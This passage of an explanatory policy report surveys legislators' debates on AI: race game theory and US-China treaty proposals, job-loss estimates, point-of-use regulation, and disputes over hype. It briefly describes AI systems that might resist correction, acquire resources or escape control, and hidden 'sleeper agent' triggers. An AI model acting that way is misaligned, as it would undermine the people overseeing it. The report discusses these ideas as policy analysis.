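Moran then asked where the "red line" was that China must not cross. Beall said the danger starts when an AI system can build its own successors. Moran agreed, said it reminded him of the days when America established itself as a superpower, and concluded that "we have to win this race". Beall had been describing the point at which people might lose control of AI, but Moran seems to have understood it as a goal the United States should reach first.

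### When racing pays

A payoff table, which gives each side's score for every combination of choices, helps show what Tokuda and Moran disagree about. Suppose the United States and a rival can each race or hold back. If both hold back, each scores 0. A country that gets advanced AI first and keeps control of it scores +10, and the other scores −10. If the first country loses control, both score −100. If both race, each has an equal chance of coming first. These scores are illustrative, and nobody at the hearing gave a probability of losing control.

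| Choices | US score if the winner is certain to keep control | US score with a 5% chance of losing control | US score with a 20% chance of losing control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| US races, rival holds back | +10 | +4.5 | −12 |
| US holds back, rival races | −10 | −14.5 | −28 |
| Both race | 0 | −5 | −20 |

The +4.5, for example, is the expected score from a 95% chance of gaining 10 and a 5% chance of losing 100. The rival's scores are the same, but with the two middle rows swapped.

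If the winner is certain to keep control, racing is the better choice for the United States whatever the rival does. Speaker Johnson and Mahnken describe this case, which is also Beall's first race. With a 5% risk of losing control, racing is still the better choice for each country, but if both race, each gets −5 instead of the 0 it would get if neither raced. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries would gain from a binding agreement but would be tempted to cheat on it.

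At 20%, a country that races while the other holds back expects to lose 12, so it is no longer tempted to race alone. But if the rival is racing, the United States still loses less by racing too (−20) than by holding back (−28). Each country does best by matching the other, so the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do.

With these scores, racing against a country that holds back is worthwhile only if the risk of losing control is below about 9%. In general, it is worthwhile only if the chance of keeping control times the value of winning exceeds the chance of losing control times the harm of the catastrophe. For someone who thinks losing control would be a hundred times as bad as losing to China, rather than ten times, the threshold falls to about 1%.

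The same numbers show how much verification an agreement needs. At a 20% risk, the United States should hold back unless it thinks the chance that its rival is secretly racing is above 60%. At a 10% risk, even a 10% chance of secret racing makes holding back a gamble. So people who are very frightened of superintelligence can accept a loosely policed treaty, while people who are only fairly worried need one that is almost impossible to cheat on.

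The table leaves out two complications. First, Clark believes that American developers are less likely than Chinese ones to lose control, which would strengthen the case for racing because an American win would replace a riskier Chinese one. Second, competition may make everyone careless, which would weaken the case. If one country racing alone had a 10% chance of losing control, and a second entrant pushed that above 19%, the second country would do better to drop out even if its rival continued. Sobel makes a similar argument for a British ban that doesn't wait for other countries.

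### What an inspector could check

Mahnken told the hearing that export controls had slowed the spread of nuclear weapons because the technology was well defined and few people had it. Neither is true of AI software. Clark said one of Anthropic's teams would need about a month to test an outside model for hidden "sleeper agent" behaviour, in which a system acts normally until a particular word or phrase triggers it. At that pace, an inspector who had to check every Chinese model for unwelcome abilities would soon fall behind.

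Chips, like the data centres that house them, are easier to check, and only a few companies can make the best ones. Moolenaar's Chip Security Act would require a way to verify where advanced chips are. He wants to stop smuggling, but inspectors could use the same information to enforce a treaty. They would probably miss some chips, given the 100,000 that were smuggled. Whether that matters depends on how many chips a secret programme would need, which none of the witnesses was asked.

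### Khanna's letters and the September hearing

In June 2025 Khanna asked about testing and about jobs for young graduates, but did not mention a treaty. By September 2026 he was the Select Committee's senior Democrat, and he wrote to the heads of three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, that "neither the US nor China wins if humans lose control of this technology". IANS's *US lawmaker warns of catastrophic AI risks* (2026) describes the letters.

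Khanna had already asked the three Chinese companies to join American laboratories in a commitment to "pace the frontier", that is, to slow development until safeguards caught up. The phrase echoes a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,100 employees of American AI companies asked their government for tools to slow AI if necessary (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Khanna set a deadline of 22 September, and none of the Chinese companies replied.

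The next day a congressional hearing examined whether the United States and China could reach a binding, enforceable and verifiable agreement on catastrophic AI risks. It was apparently a "shadow hearing", which the minority party holds without a committee's formal powers. Khanna later recalled setting out five principles for a treaty at the Democrats' previous shadow hearing, according to IANS's *Ro Khanna says US Congress must regulate, tax AI to protect jobs* (2026). They were a global pause on self-improving AI, a global pause on AGI, compulsory kill switches, compulsory audits, and "robust verification to ensure Beijing plays by these rules". He defined AGI as AI that "exceeds human capabilities", which is closer to what most people call superintelligence.

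In his second round of letters, Khanna asked the Chinese companies whether they were building self-improving systems, when they expected to reach AGI or superintelligence, and whether they could disable a system that escaped control. He also asked how they tested models before release, and whether they would admit independent inspectors and join technical working groups on verification. He told them each refusal to help would "only strengthen the case" for a treaty between governments.

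Speaker Johnson could draw the opposite lesson from the Chinese companies' silence, that China does not intend to slow down, but the silence is weak evidence for either view. A Chinese company probably could not make a promise like that to an American congressman without Beijing's approval, and Khanna's second letters also accused the companies of involvement in human rights abuses and of illicitly copying American models.

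Khanna's letter to Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, may be more useful. It requested formal assessments of how well the United States could respond if someone lost control of an advanced system, and of how well Xi Jinping and the Chinese Communist Party understand the catastrophic risks. Mahnken had only suspected that nobody in China was discussing those risks. Chinese leaders who put the risk at 20% would have their own reasons to hold back when the United States does, while leaders who put it at zero would race regardless of what they signed. Khanna also urged the agencies to develop ways to monitor China's leading laboratories, which would give Washington some ability to check an agreement without relying on Chinese cooperation.

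Khanna (2026) also took the case to conservative readers in a Fox News article, *US and China can't afford an AI arms race*, which proposed a treaty with a global pause on superintelligence. According to Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, he also planned a domestic bill, the Human Control Over AI Act, which would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist. Like the Sanders–Casar bill, it would bind American companies whether or not China agreed to anything.

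Other Democrats asked for less. In a letter on 18 September, 29 House members, including Casar, urged the administration to seek shared red lines and a crisis channel with China, to deal with "the dangers that neither country can manage alone" (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China*, 2026). A crisis channel could make an accident less damaging without slowing either country's AI development, so even those determined to reach advanced AI first have little reason to oppose it. Speaker Johnson rejected a transnational agency to regulate AI, but he expected President Trump and Xi to "make commitments to one another" when they met that month.

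Khanna still wants the United States to win the AI race. At another shadow hearing, reported on 4 December, he called losing it to China "an economic and national security nightmare". He argued that Congress could regulate and tax AI only if the best AI was American. He accepted that a comprehensive treaty would not happen soon under Trump. He proposed starting with narrower problems, such as AI-driven cyberattacks on the internet, which he said would hurt China just as much.

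His two aims are easier to reconcile from an American perspective than from a Chinese one. A global pause that began while the United States was ahead would preserve its lead, and the Chinese experts quoted in the Global Times already see American calls to slow down as an attempt to do that.

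## The case for treating jobs and concentrated power as the main danger

Many legislators fear that even if the United States beats China and every AI system does exactly what its owners want, most people could end up poorer and with less say in how they are governed. Senator Bernie Sanders shares this fear, though he also fears superintelligence. In his Guardian article *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, he asked how people would feed their families if AI and robots eliminated millions of jobs, and whether the technology would "give even more power to the Oligarchs" who control it.

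The argument is that AI would make powerful people less dependent on everyone else's cooperation. Most people live on wages, and if machines do their work, the money goes to the machines' owners unless a government redistributes it. Workers who aren't needed can't win much by striking, while the owners have more to spend on politics. Sanders also warns about surveillance and war. Larry Ellison, co-founder of the software company Oracle, has predicted that constant recording will keep citizens "on their best behavior". Sanders argues that leaders hesitate to start wars because the public reacts badly to deaths, and that armies of robots might remove that restraint.

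Some conservatives agree. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, told a conference in September 2025 that AI threatened the working man. He criticized transhumanism, the ambition to transcend the human condition through technology, as an effort to "concentrate power among a small elite" (Senator Josh Hawley's office, *Senator Hawley Warns ‘AI Threatens the Working Man’ at NatCon5*, 2025).

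### How Senate staff arrived at 97 million jobs

In October 2025, Sanders's staff on the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP) estimated in *The Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers* that AI and automation could replace 97 million American jobs within ten years. They put the losses at 47% of jobs for truck drivers, 64% for accountants, and 89% for fast food and counter workers. Sanders was the committee's senior minority member, so these estimates were not findings of the whole committee.

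The staff began with O*NET, a catalogue of occupations sponsored by the Department of Labor, which had detailed task lists for 774 occupations, 15,638 tasks in all. They asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, how far AI and machines could automate each task in the next ten years. The model rated each task as impossible to automate, automatable with a person still involved, partly automatable or fully automatable. The staff combined these ratings into a score for each occupation, counting core tasks twice as much as supplemental ones. They converted the score into a percentage of workers displaced, multiplied that by the number of people in the occupation in 2023, and added up the results.

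The estimate depends heavily on how the staff convert scores into lost jobs, which they do not explain. Suppose an occupation has 100,000 workers, four core tasks and two supplemental ones. The model rates two core tasks and both supplemental tasks as fully automatable, and the other two as impossible to automate. Core tasks count double, so the occupation scores six points out of ten, or 60%. If that means 60% of workers go, 60,000 people lose their jobs. But all 100,000 could instead stay and spend their time on the remaining tasks. If the score reflects working time, each of them could then serve two and a half times as many customers, so nobody would have to leave if demand grew that much. Demand for legal advice might grow that much, but demand for burgers will not.

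The estimate also depends on robots as much as on chatbots. The 20 hardest-hit occupations account for 32 million of the lost jobs, and about 15 million of those are in mainly physical work, such as stocking shelves, cleaning and looking after people at home. The total does not include new jobs. Nobody could check the model's ratings, because they are predictions of what machines will be able to do by 2035.

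The staff admitted that "no one knows exactly what will happen" and called their result "one potential future in which corporations decide to aggressively push forward". Sanders left out these caveats in the Guardian, where he wrote that the report had "found" that AI could replace nearly 100 million jobs.

### What economists and other critics objected

*Bernie Sanders' misguided AI jobs panic* (Pethokoukis, 2025) pointed out that automating a task is different from eliminating a job. Pethokoukis guessed that the staff had assumed that if machines could do 60–70% of a job's tasks, 60–70% of the workers would lose their jobs, though he admitted that the method was too unclear to be sure.

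The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, accused the staff of the "lump-of-labor fallacy", the belief that there is a fixed amount of work to do. ITIF's *Bernie Sanders’ Worker Dystopia* (2025) argues that automation lowers prices or raises wages and profits, and people spend the savings, which creates jobs elsewhere. The staff had partly anticipated this, writing that a factory worker can't be told to "learn to code if artificial labor also takes the coding job". The disagreement is about whether people will still do some work better or more cheaply than machines. ITIF thinks they will, because AI is "just software" and has limits. Past automation, which left people plenty to do, supports ITIF's view. But if AI could match people across most cognitive tasks, employers might meet the new demand with more AI.

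ITIF also cited a famous earlier estimate by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, who put 47% of US jobs at high risk of automation. ITIF says they rated insurance underwriters most at risk and recreational therapists safest. Between 2013 and 2021, the number of underwriters grew by 16.4%, while the number of recreational therapists fell by 8.9%. These results count against the estimate, but they cover only two occupations and stop before the release of ChatGPT. ITIF also misdescribed the staff's method, saying it relied on ranking tasks by complexity.

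Rinehart (2025), in *Senator Sanders' AI Report Ignores the Data on AI and Inequality*, compared the number with normal job turnover. Four to six million American jobs end every month, or 480 to 720 million in a decade, so 100 million would be at most about a fifth of the total. This is reassuring only if new jobs keep appearing. In much of normal turnover, someone else fills the job a worker leaves, whereas the staff were counting jobs that would disappear. A better comparison is ITIF's figure for people who lose their jobs to downsizing or closures, about 6% of workers a year. Using Rinehart's figure of 170 million workers, that is roughly 10 million people a year. The staff's estimate would nearly double this by adding 9.7 million a year.

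Rinehart also cited studies in which AI tools helped the weakest performers most, in work such as customer support and software development. That could narrow the gap between workers who do the same job, but not necessarily the gap between workers and owners, which is what worries Sanders.

Sanders has critics on the left too. Scherer, in *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*, objected to using a chatbot to make policy and accused Sanders of repeating the industry's claims about how powerful its products are. Sanders's staff did quote Elon Musk, Bill Gates and the heads of several companies, some of whom profit when investors believe AI can replace workers. Scherer thinks a crash in AI investment threatens more jobs than automation does.

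### Work, friendship and purpose

Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, said in a speech in Paris that AI would probably be bigger than "the printing press or advanced medicine or the internet", according to his office's release *Murphy Delivers Speech on Dangers of Unregulated AI During CODEL to Europe*. He warned that, without regulation, it threatened both the economy and Americans' spiritual health. He seems to mean that people find purpose in working, thinking and caring for one another, and may hand too much of this to machines. At a Senate hearing on AI in schools, his office reported, he said children had already outsourced "critical thinking" and "friendship". At the Munich Security Conference, he also accused AI companies of trying to consolidate their power over government and society at workers' expense, according to *Murphy In Munich On AI*, another release from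 his office.

The Archbishop of Canterbury made a similar case when she opened a House of Lords debate on 5 June 2026, which Westminster Brief reproduced. She described "dignified work" as a source of meaning and warned that AI gives great power to those who own and control it.

If Murphy and the archbishop are right, sending money to people who lose their jobs will not be enough, and children could be harmed even if their parents stay employed. But this part of the argument is the hardest to test. Murphy drew partly on what he had seen as a parent, and the archbishop's evidence on declining thinking skills included research on smartphones and children's screen time, which may have little to do with AI.

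Murphy also told TIME (2025) that it would be "good politics for whichever party takes more seriously the threat to jobs".

### What legislators propose

Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic congresswoman from New York, want to halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres. They announced their bill in March 2026, and Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June. The Senate version, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, would keep the halt in place until Congress passed laws that require federal approval of AI products before release, set policies to prevent AI from displacing workers, and create a way to share AI companies' wealth with the public. Data centres built afterwards could not raise consumers' electricity bills, and local communities could reject proposed centres. The bill would also ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries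 without comparable laws, which would make it harder for companies to move their data centres abroad.

The moratorium would not directly save jobs, because existing data centres could keep running. But it would give companies that want to build more a reason to accept protections for workers. No law could prevent all displacement, so Congress would have to decide how much protection was enough. The moratorium would last until the new laws expressly ended it.

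When the bill appeared, the Associated Press thought it unlikely to advance, in a report that PBS published as *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026). Its prospects improved in November, when the Democrats won both houses of Congress. Jim McGovern of Massachusetts and Chellie Pingree of Maine then joined two newly elected members in calling for a moratorium, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Hawley called for one too. Pingree, though, talked about energy prices, pollution and strain on the grid, so supporting a moratorium does not show that a legislator expects mass unemployment.

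Matt Hasan, an economist quoted in Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026), called a national moratorium "a blunt and economically costly response". Bolt (2026) writes in *Sanders Admits AI Data Center Ban Could Cause a Recession*, on the conservative site Townhall, that Sanders has acknowledged a moratorium could cause a recession. A recession would put people out of work sooner than the automation he fears.

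The best known of the HELP staff's many other proposals is a 32-hour week with no loss of pay, which would share out the remaining work. If employers needed a fifth fewer hours, cutting everyone's week from 40 hours to 32 could keep them all employed. But the staff's own forecast implies a much bigger fall. If 97 million of 170 million jobs disappeared and nothing replaced them, keeping everyone employed would require a week of about 17 hours.

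They also want a robot tax, an excise on AI and automation that would fund help for displaced workers. Rinehart doubts that anyone can define a robot well enough to tax it. For example, factories use programmable controllers on lines where people still run the machines and check the products, so a tax on the controllers would also fall on semi-automated work. The staff would also expand unemployment insurance. Chueri and Törnberg (2026) found in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, a study of 33 countries, that income support of this kind rarely comes up in parliaments.

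To spread ownership and power, the staff would make large companies give workers at least 20% of their stock over ten years and let them elect at least 45% of the board, an idea borrowed from Germany. These measures reach people through their employers, so they would help fewer people as companies cut jobs. The staff also propose severance pay in shares for workers laid off because of AI. Sanders has also proposed an AI sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund that could reach people who never worked for an AI company. Baker, an economist who calls himself a big fan of Sanders, replies in *Just Say No to Bernie Sanders's AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that President Trump is already showing why governments should not be directly involved in running private businesses. A fund might move power from billionaires to whoever controls the government rather than spread it.

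In Germany, Green and Left members of the Bundestag have concentrated on how employers use AI. According to Chueri and Törnberg, these members demand that workers have rights to information, explanation and human oversight when software makes decisions about them. These rights would help people who still have jobs but would not stop an employer from cutting posts.

British peers put more weight on education and regulation. In the June debate, one peer asked for schools to teach empathy, judgement and craft, because AI was better than pupils at producing predictable answers. A former science minister called for regulation, citing a Barclays study suggesting that humanoid robots might take 70–90% of jobs in fields such as construction, manufacturing and warehousing within 10 to 15 years. Valerie Foushee, a Democratic congresswoman from North Carolina, wants more retraining, but that will work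 only if the jobs people train for survive.

### The case that AI will create work

Other politicians think that slowing AI down would harm workers more. House Speaker Mike Johnson has argued that overregulation could stifle innovation and American competitiveness (Fortune, 2025). Singapore's government has put AI adoption at the centre of its economic and workforce strategy. Chueri and Törnberg found that conservative and liberal parties in many countries present AI mainly as an opportunity.

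ITIF's best argument is that wages can't keep rising unless workers produce more. It blames slow wage growth on slow productivity growth, and sees AI as the most promising way to speed that up. On this view, if a country protects every existing job, the next generation will live no better than its parents. Sanders accepts that AI will make the economy more productive, but doubts that workers will get much of the gain. ITIF replies that competition forces companies to pass savings on. That is plausible for supermarkets, but less so for AI itself if only a few companies own the best systems.

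As an example of higher productivity, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that AI and better computer systems would let the tax service carry on without disruption after losing 11% of its staff. Taxpayers gain if he is right, but the people who left need other jobs. OpenAI (2025) argues that new kinds of work reliably appear, citing a study in which most Americans worked in occupations that did not exist in 1940. In the Lords, the peer who wanted schools to change expected machines to take over more screen-based work. The same peer thought customers would pay more for live performance, personal service and handmade goods, but it is unclear how many people could earn a living that way.

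### What has happened to jobs so far

When the HELP staff published their estimate, researchers at Yale's Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution had found little disruption across the economy since ChatGPT's release, according to Particle.news' *Senate Staff Report Warns AI Could Displace Nearly 100 Million U.S. Jobs*. Representative Foushee's office (2025) was more pessimistic. It reported that American employers announced 153,074 job cuts in October 2025, nearly three times September's total, and 1.1 million over the year to that point. But these figures include cuts made for any reason. Scherer argues that many companies, especially those that overhired during the pandemic, blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway.

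The evidence had shifted somewhat by May 2026. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, reported signs of rising productivity in its *Preliminary Findings Task Force Report* (2026), along with "some pressure" on occupations exposed to AI and on entry-level jobs. The productivity finding weakens Scherer's claim that AI has produced no measurable productivity gains. He also relied on a 2025 study in which AI slowed programmers by 19%, but coding systems have improved a great deal since then.

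These changes are much smaller than the HELP staff's forecast would imply if the losses came at a steady rate, with between five and six million jobs gone by May 2026. Either fewer jobs have been lost, or most of the people affected quickly found other work, as ITIF would expect. The staff could reply that the losses will come later, once robots are cheap and companies have reorganised around AI.

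JPMorgan Chase, one of the companies the staff examined, expects its operations workforce to shrink by about 10% over five years while the business grows by more than 25%. Each employee would then handle about 40% more work. This forecast supports the staff's claim that a growing company can need fewer people. But the staff predicted a far faster decline for office clerks, expecting AI to replace two-thirds of them within ten years.

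## The case for regulating present uses rather than speculative dangers

British ministers want to regulate AI mainly at the point of use. A company that sells software for reading medical scans answers to the medicines regulator, and one that uses a similar model to sort job applicants answers to the data protection regulator. On this view, Parliament doesn't have to decide whether superintelligence is possible, because existing regulators can deal with each harm as it appears.

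Ministers and pro-innovation legislators want to concentrate on present uses because they worry that fear of catastrophe will hold back a useful technology. Some of the AI industry's harshest critics want the same focus, but because they think this fear makes AI companies look more powerful than they are and draws attention away from bias, surveillance and bad working conditions.

### The British government's policy

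Baroness Lloyd gave the government's main reason for regulating present uses when she answered Lord Hunt's question about superintelligence in January 2026. In the transcript on Westminster Brief, she called AI "a general-purpose technology with a wide range of applications". The same model can write advertisements or help diagnose cancer, and a regulator that already understands medicine can judge the medical use better than a new AI authority could.

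Labour's manifesto had promised binding rules for powerful models. Eighteen months later, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, complained that the government had not even published a consultation on them. Baroness Lloyd replied that existing regulators were already acting. The data protection regulator had issued guidance on AI, and the medicines regulator was working on a "sandbox", a scheme for trying out AI medical devices under supervision. Neither measure governs how a company trains or tests a powerful model before anyone uses it, which was the subject of the manifesto promise.

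Baroness Harding of Winscombe, a Conservative, challenged the idea that lawmakers have to wait for the technology. She said that in 1982 the government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to work out an ethical framework for human embryology, long before much of the science was possible. She suggested a similar commission on superintelligence. Warnock's committee is a good precedent, because it proposed a 14-day limit on growing human embryos for research, and Parliament made that law in 1990, decades before any laboratory could have broken it. But an embryo's age is easy to measure, and nobody has found an equally clear line for superintelligence.

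In the House of Commons on 20 May, an MP asked Kanishka Narayan whether voluntary commitments were enough when leading scientists were comparing AI's risks to nuclear and biological threats. According to Westminster Brief, Narayan pointed to rules that apply at the point of use, new powers over illegal content from chatbots, and the AI Security Institute. None of the legal powers he mentioned was designed for an AI system that escapes control.

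Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, then argued that the policy was failing on present harms too. The Institute's testing had not stopped Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, from producing more than 3 million sexualised images. Narayan replied that some of those images were illegal. But the law applied only once the images existed, and Dodds asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach. Legislators can care mainly about present harms and still want rules that apply before a model is released.

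Narayan also defended the policy on economic grounds, telling MPs that the government had delivered 75% of its AI action plan and that IT and AI had driven a revival in productivity. The 75% figure counts completed government actions, so it is not evidence of growth.

### "Less Hype, More Help"

American supporters of AI adoption made their case at "Less Hype, More Help", a Senate subcommittee hearing on 3 March 2026. Legis1's *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat* (2026) described the hearing as a deliberate move away from doomsday scenarios. A summary by Nimitz Tech (2026), a newsletter on technology hearings, includes no questions from senators about extinction or AI escaping control. Three of the four witnesses came from companies that sell AI or robots.

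Ted Budd, the North Carolina Republican who chaired the hearing, expected AI to raise wages, detect cancer earlier and help bring manufacturing back to the United States. In his opening statement, he acknowledged that people worry about their jobs and children, but he was more concerned that China would spread AI through its economy faster than the United States would (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Senator Budd Chairs Subcommittee Hearing to Evaluate Innovative Deployment of AI*, 2026).

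Brittany Ng, who runs the US maritime business of the engineering company Siemens, argued in *Written Testimony of Ms. Brittany Ng* (2026) that the United States is good at inventing AI but slow to adopt it, and that the advantage will go to whoever uses AI best in factories and shipyards. A country could gain that advantage without ever building superintelligence. Ng reported that industrial AI had halved machine downtime, cut energy use by 20% and made quality control 99.99% accurate. These figures come from Siemens, which sells such systems, and may describe its best results.

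Ng asked Congress not to let rules written for consumer products slow down industrial AI, which already has to meet strict safety standards. This is a strong argument for regulating by use, because a law written for chatbots could burden a shipyard's planning software without making anyone safer. It is a weaker argument against laws that cover only the developers of the largest models, since most shipyards will never train such a model.

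Nobody at the hearing claimed that AI was harmless. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the full committee, had conceded beforehand that AI's growth was "not entirely without risks" and named the job market and children's use of AI as concerns, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Budd Announces Subcommittee Hearing on March 3rd* (2026). Tammy Baldwin of Wisconsin, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, wanted workers to help design the systems they would have to use. She also raised reports that federal officials had pressed companies to deploy AI without adequate safeguards.

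The fourth witness, Mark Muro of the Brookings Institution, cited an estimate that generative AI could disrupt at least half the tasks of 30% of workers (Muro 2026, *Written statement*). He proposed more retraining, wage insurance and temporary income support, partly because, he warned, people would lose confidence in AI without such help.

### Predictions that failed

Supporters of this position often cite past predictions about technology that proved wrong. Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, said at the hearing that repeated predictions of mass unemployment from automation had not come true. Budd asked why forecasters had wrongly expected AI to replace radiologists. Demetri Giannikopoulos, whose company makes software for radiologists, answered that the work needs human judgement, especially in unusual cases.

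The radiology forecast is a good reason to distrust forecasts that give confident dates. But it concerned one profession and software built for narrow tasks, so it tells us little about AI that could match people at most cognitive work. Damion Shelton, co-founder of a company that makes humanoid robots, told Moreno that change was happening at a different speed this time and affecting knowledge work in new ways.

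Hodan Omaar of ITIF, the think tank that criticised the HELP staff's jobs estimate, had made a similar argument about extinction at a Senate forum in December 2023. Omaar's *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* compared fears of "God-like AI" to the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Some physicists took that possibility seriously enough to write papers about it. The collider started up in 2008, no dangerous black hole appeared, and Omaar concluded that halting the research would have been a mistake.

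Physicists could check whether the collider was dangerous, however, because cosmic rays with more energy than the collider produces have been hitting the Earth for billions of years without destroying it. Nobody has comparable evidence about superintelligence.

Omaar suggested an institute modelled on the search for extraterrestrial life, because experts disagreed about AGI and legislators could not tell who was right. The institute would agree on a definition of AGI, develop tests for it and prepare a plan in case someone built it. It would be cheap and would restrict nobody, which makes it attractive to people who think legislation is premature. But it would help only if governments still had time to act after its warning, and Sobel and Sanders doubt that they would.

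### The hype critique

Critics of the industry distrust the companies' warnings as well as their promises. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) distinguishes ordinary hype about a product, which customers can soon test, from "deep hype", which promises to transform civilisation at some unspecified date. Because there is no deadline, nobody can show that the promise has failed, and investors keep paying. Warnings of catastrophe can serve the same purpose, because if AI might end humanity, the companies building it seem extremely important and can present themselves as the right people to steer it. Belsunces Gonçalves thinks this pushes aside democratic oversight.

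This gives executives a motive to exaggerate, but a company can also profit from a true claim. Outsiders can now check some of the companies' claims about their systems' abilities. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, a written statement to Parliament, cited AI Security Institute tests showing that the length of the cyber tasks leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, roughly a fivefold increase each year.

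Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examined the academic case for existential risk. They searched two databases of scholarly journals in September 2024 and narrowed 233 results to 81 peer-reviewed papers. Many of these papers treated AI as a rival to humans or tied the danger to the moment a machine becomes conscious. Few considered who would own the infrastructure or what politics would allow. A scenario in which a machine becomes conscious and seizes power leaves out the company that builds its data centre, pays for the electricity and connects it to important systems, and governments could intervene at any of those points today.

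The review is a fair criticism of the papers it covers, but those papers may not include the best arguments. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that the debate is dominated by blogs, books and commentaries, which they left out. The usual argument about loss of control doesn't require consciousness. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) explains it in steps. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want a system to do. Whatever its goal, a system is more likely to achieve it if it keeps running and acquires resources. A sufficiently capable system with a badly specified goal might therefore resist correction.

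Bareis and colleagues also say that this kind of thinking already shapes policy, citing SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests for AI models and made companies legally liable. This example fits poorly with the view that talk of catastrophe serves the industry, because the bill would have imposed costs on AI companies. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it partly because of those costs. Some executives also prefer to talk about the present. Swoboda and colleagues mention that Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister who was then an executive at Meta, was sceptical of futuristic predictions and said current problems deserved full attention.

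Bareis and colleagues include the investor Marc Andreessen among the people who helped move existential risk to the centre of US policymaking, though he is much better known for opposing such fears. His "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) analyse in *The Stories We Govern By*, treats caution about technology as an obstacle to progress.

Oldenburg and Papyshev compare the manifesto with texts from two research organisations. One expects superintelligence to wipe out humanity. The other, the Distributed AI Research Institute, studies AI's present harms and wants communities to be able to refuse harmful systems even when they work, whereas Budd and Ng want working systems in use as soon as possible. People who hold these last two views could join forces to defeat a bill on superintelligence, then oppose each other on one about facial recognition or the monitoring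 of warehouse staff.

### Does talk of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

A 2023 *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, called on people to stop talking about an AI doomsday "when AI poses risks today". The editorial assumed that attention to one danger comes at the expense of the other.

Swoboda and colleagues break this argument into four claims: talk of extinction attracts investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that don't exist yet. They find little support for any of them. For instance, the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for why investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion. As for politicians, Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content in the same year he vetoed SB 1047.

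Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, so the paper is not a neutral assessment. Its examples show that politicians kept dealing with present harms, but they can't show whether politicians would have done more if nobody had mentioned extinction.

An experiment can make that kind of comparison, at least for the public. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to report only the favorable results afterwards.

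Hoes and Gilardi assigned each person to one of four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions, about AI as an existential threat, its immediate harms or its benefits, and the fourth read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing consistent across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how much they would matter. In the third experiment, participants rated all three.

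The headlines about existential risk made people more worried about it, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the Nature editors were right, the same headlines should have lowered concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
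|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they occur | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they occur | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

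The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce an effect at least that large. Researchers usually want it below 0.05, and Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they were testing many hypotheses. Only one effect meets that threshold, and it is an increase in concern. The drop of 0.42 in the second experiment comes very close and is the best evidence for distraction. But it did not recur in the third experiment, which was larger and had each person rate every statement instead of one chosen at random.

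Participants in every group also thought AI was both more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. Gilardi said in a University of Zurich news release that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

Legislators could behave differently from survey respondents. A respondent can rate two dangers nine out of ten each, because a high rating for one doesn't require a lower rating for the other. An MP equally worried about both may still have only one question to ask a minister, and a government has time for only so many bills. Legislators also hear about AI from lobbyists, colleagues and constituents over many months, which is hard to compare with reading five headlines once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether talk of catastrophe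 changes institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

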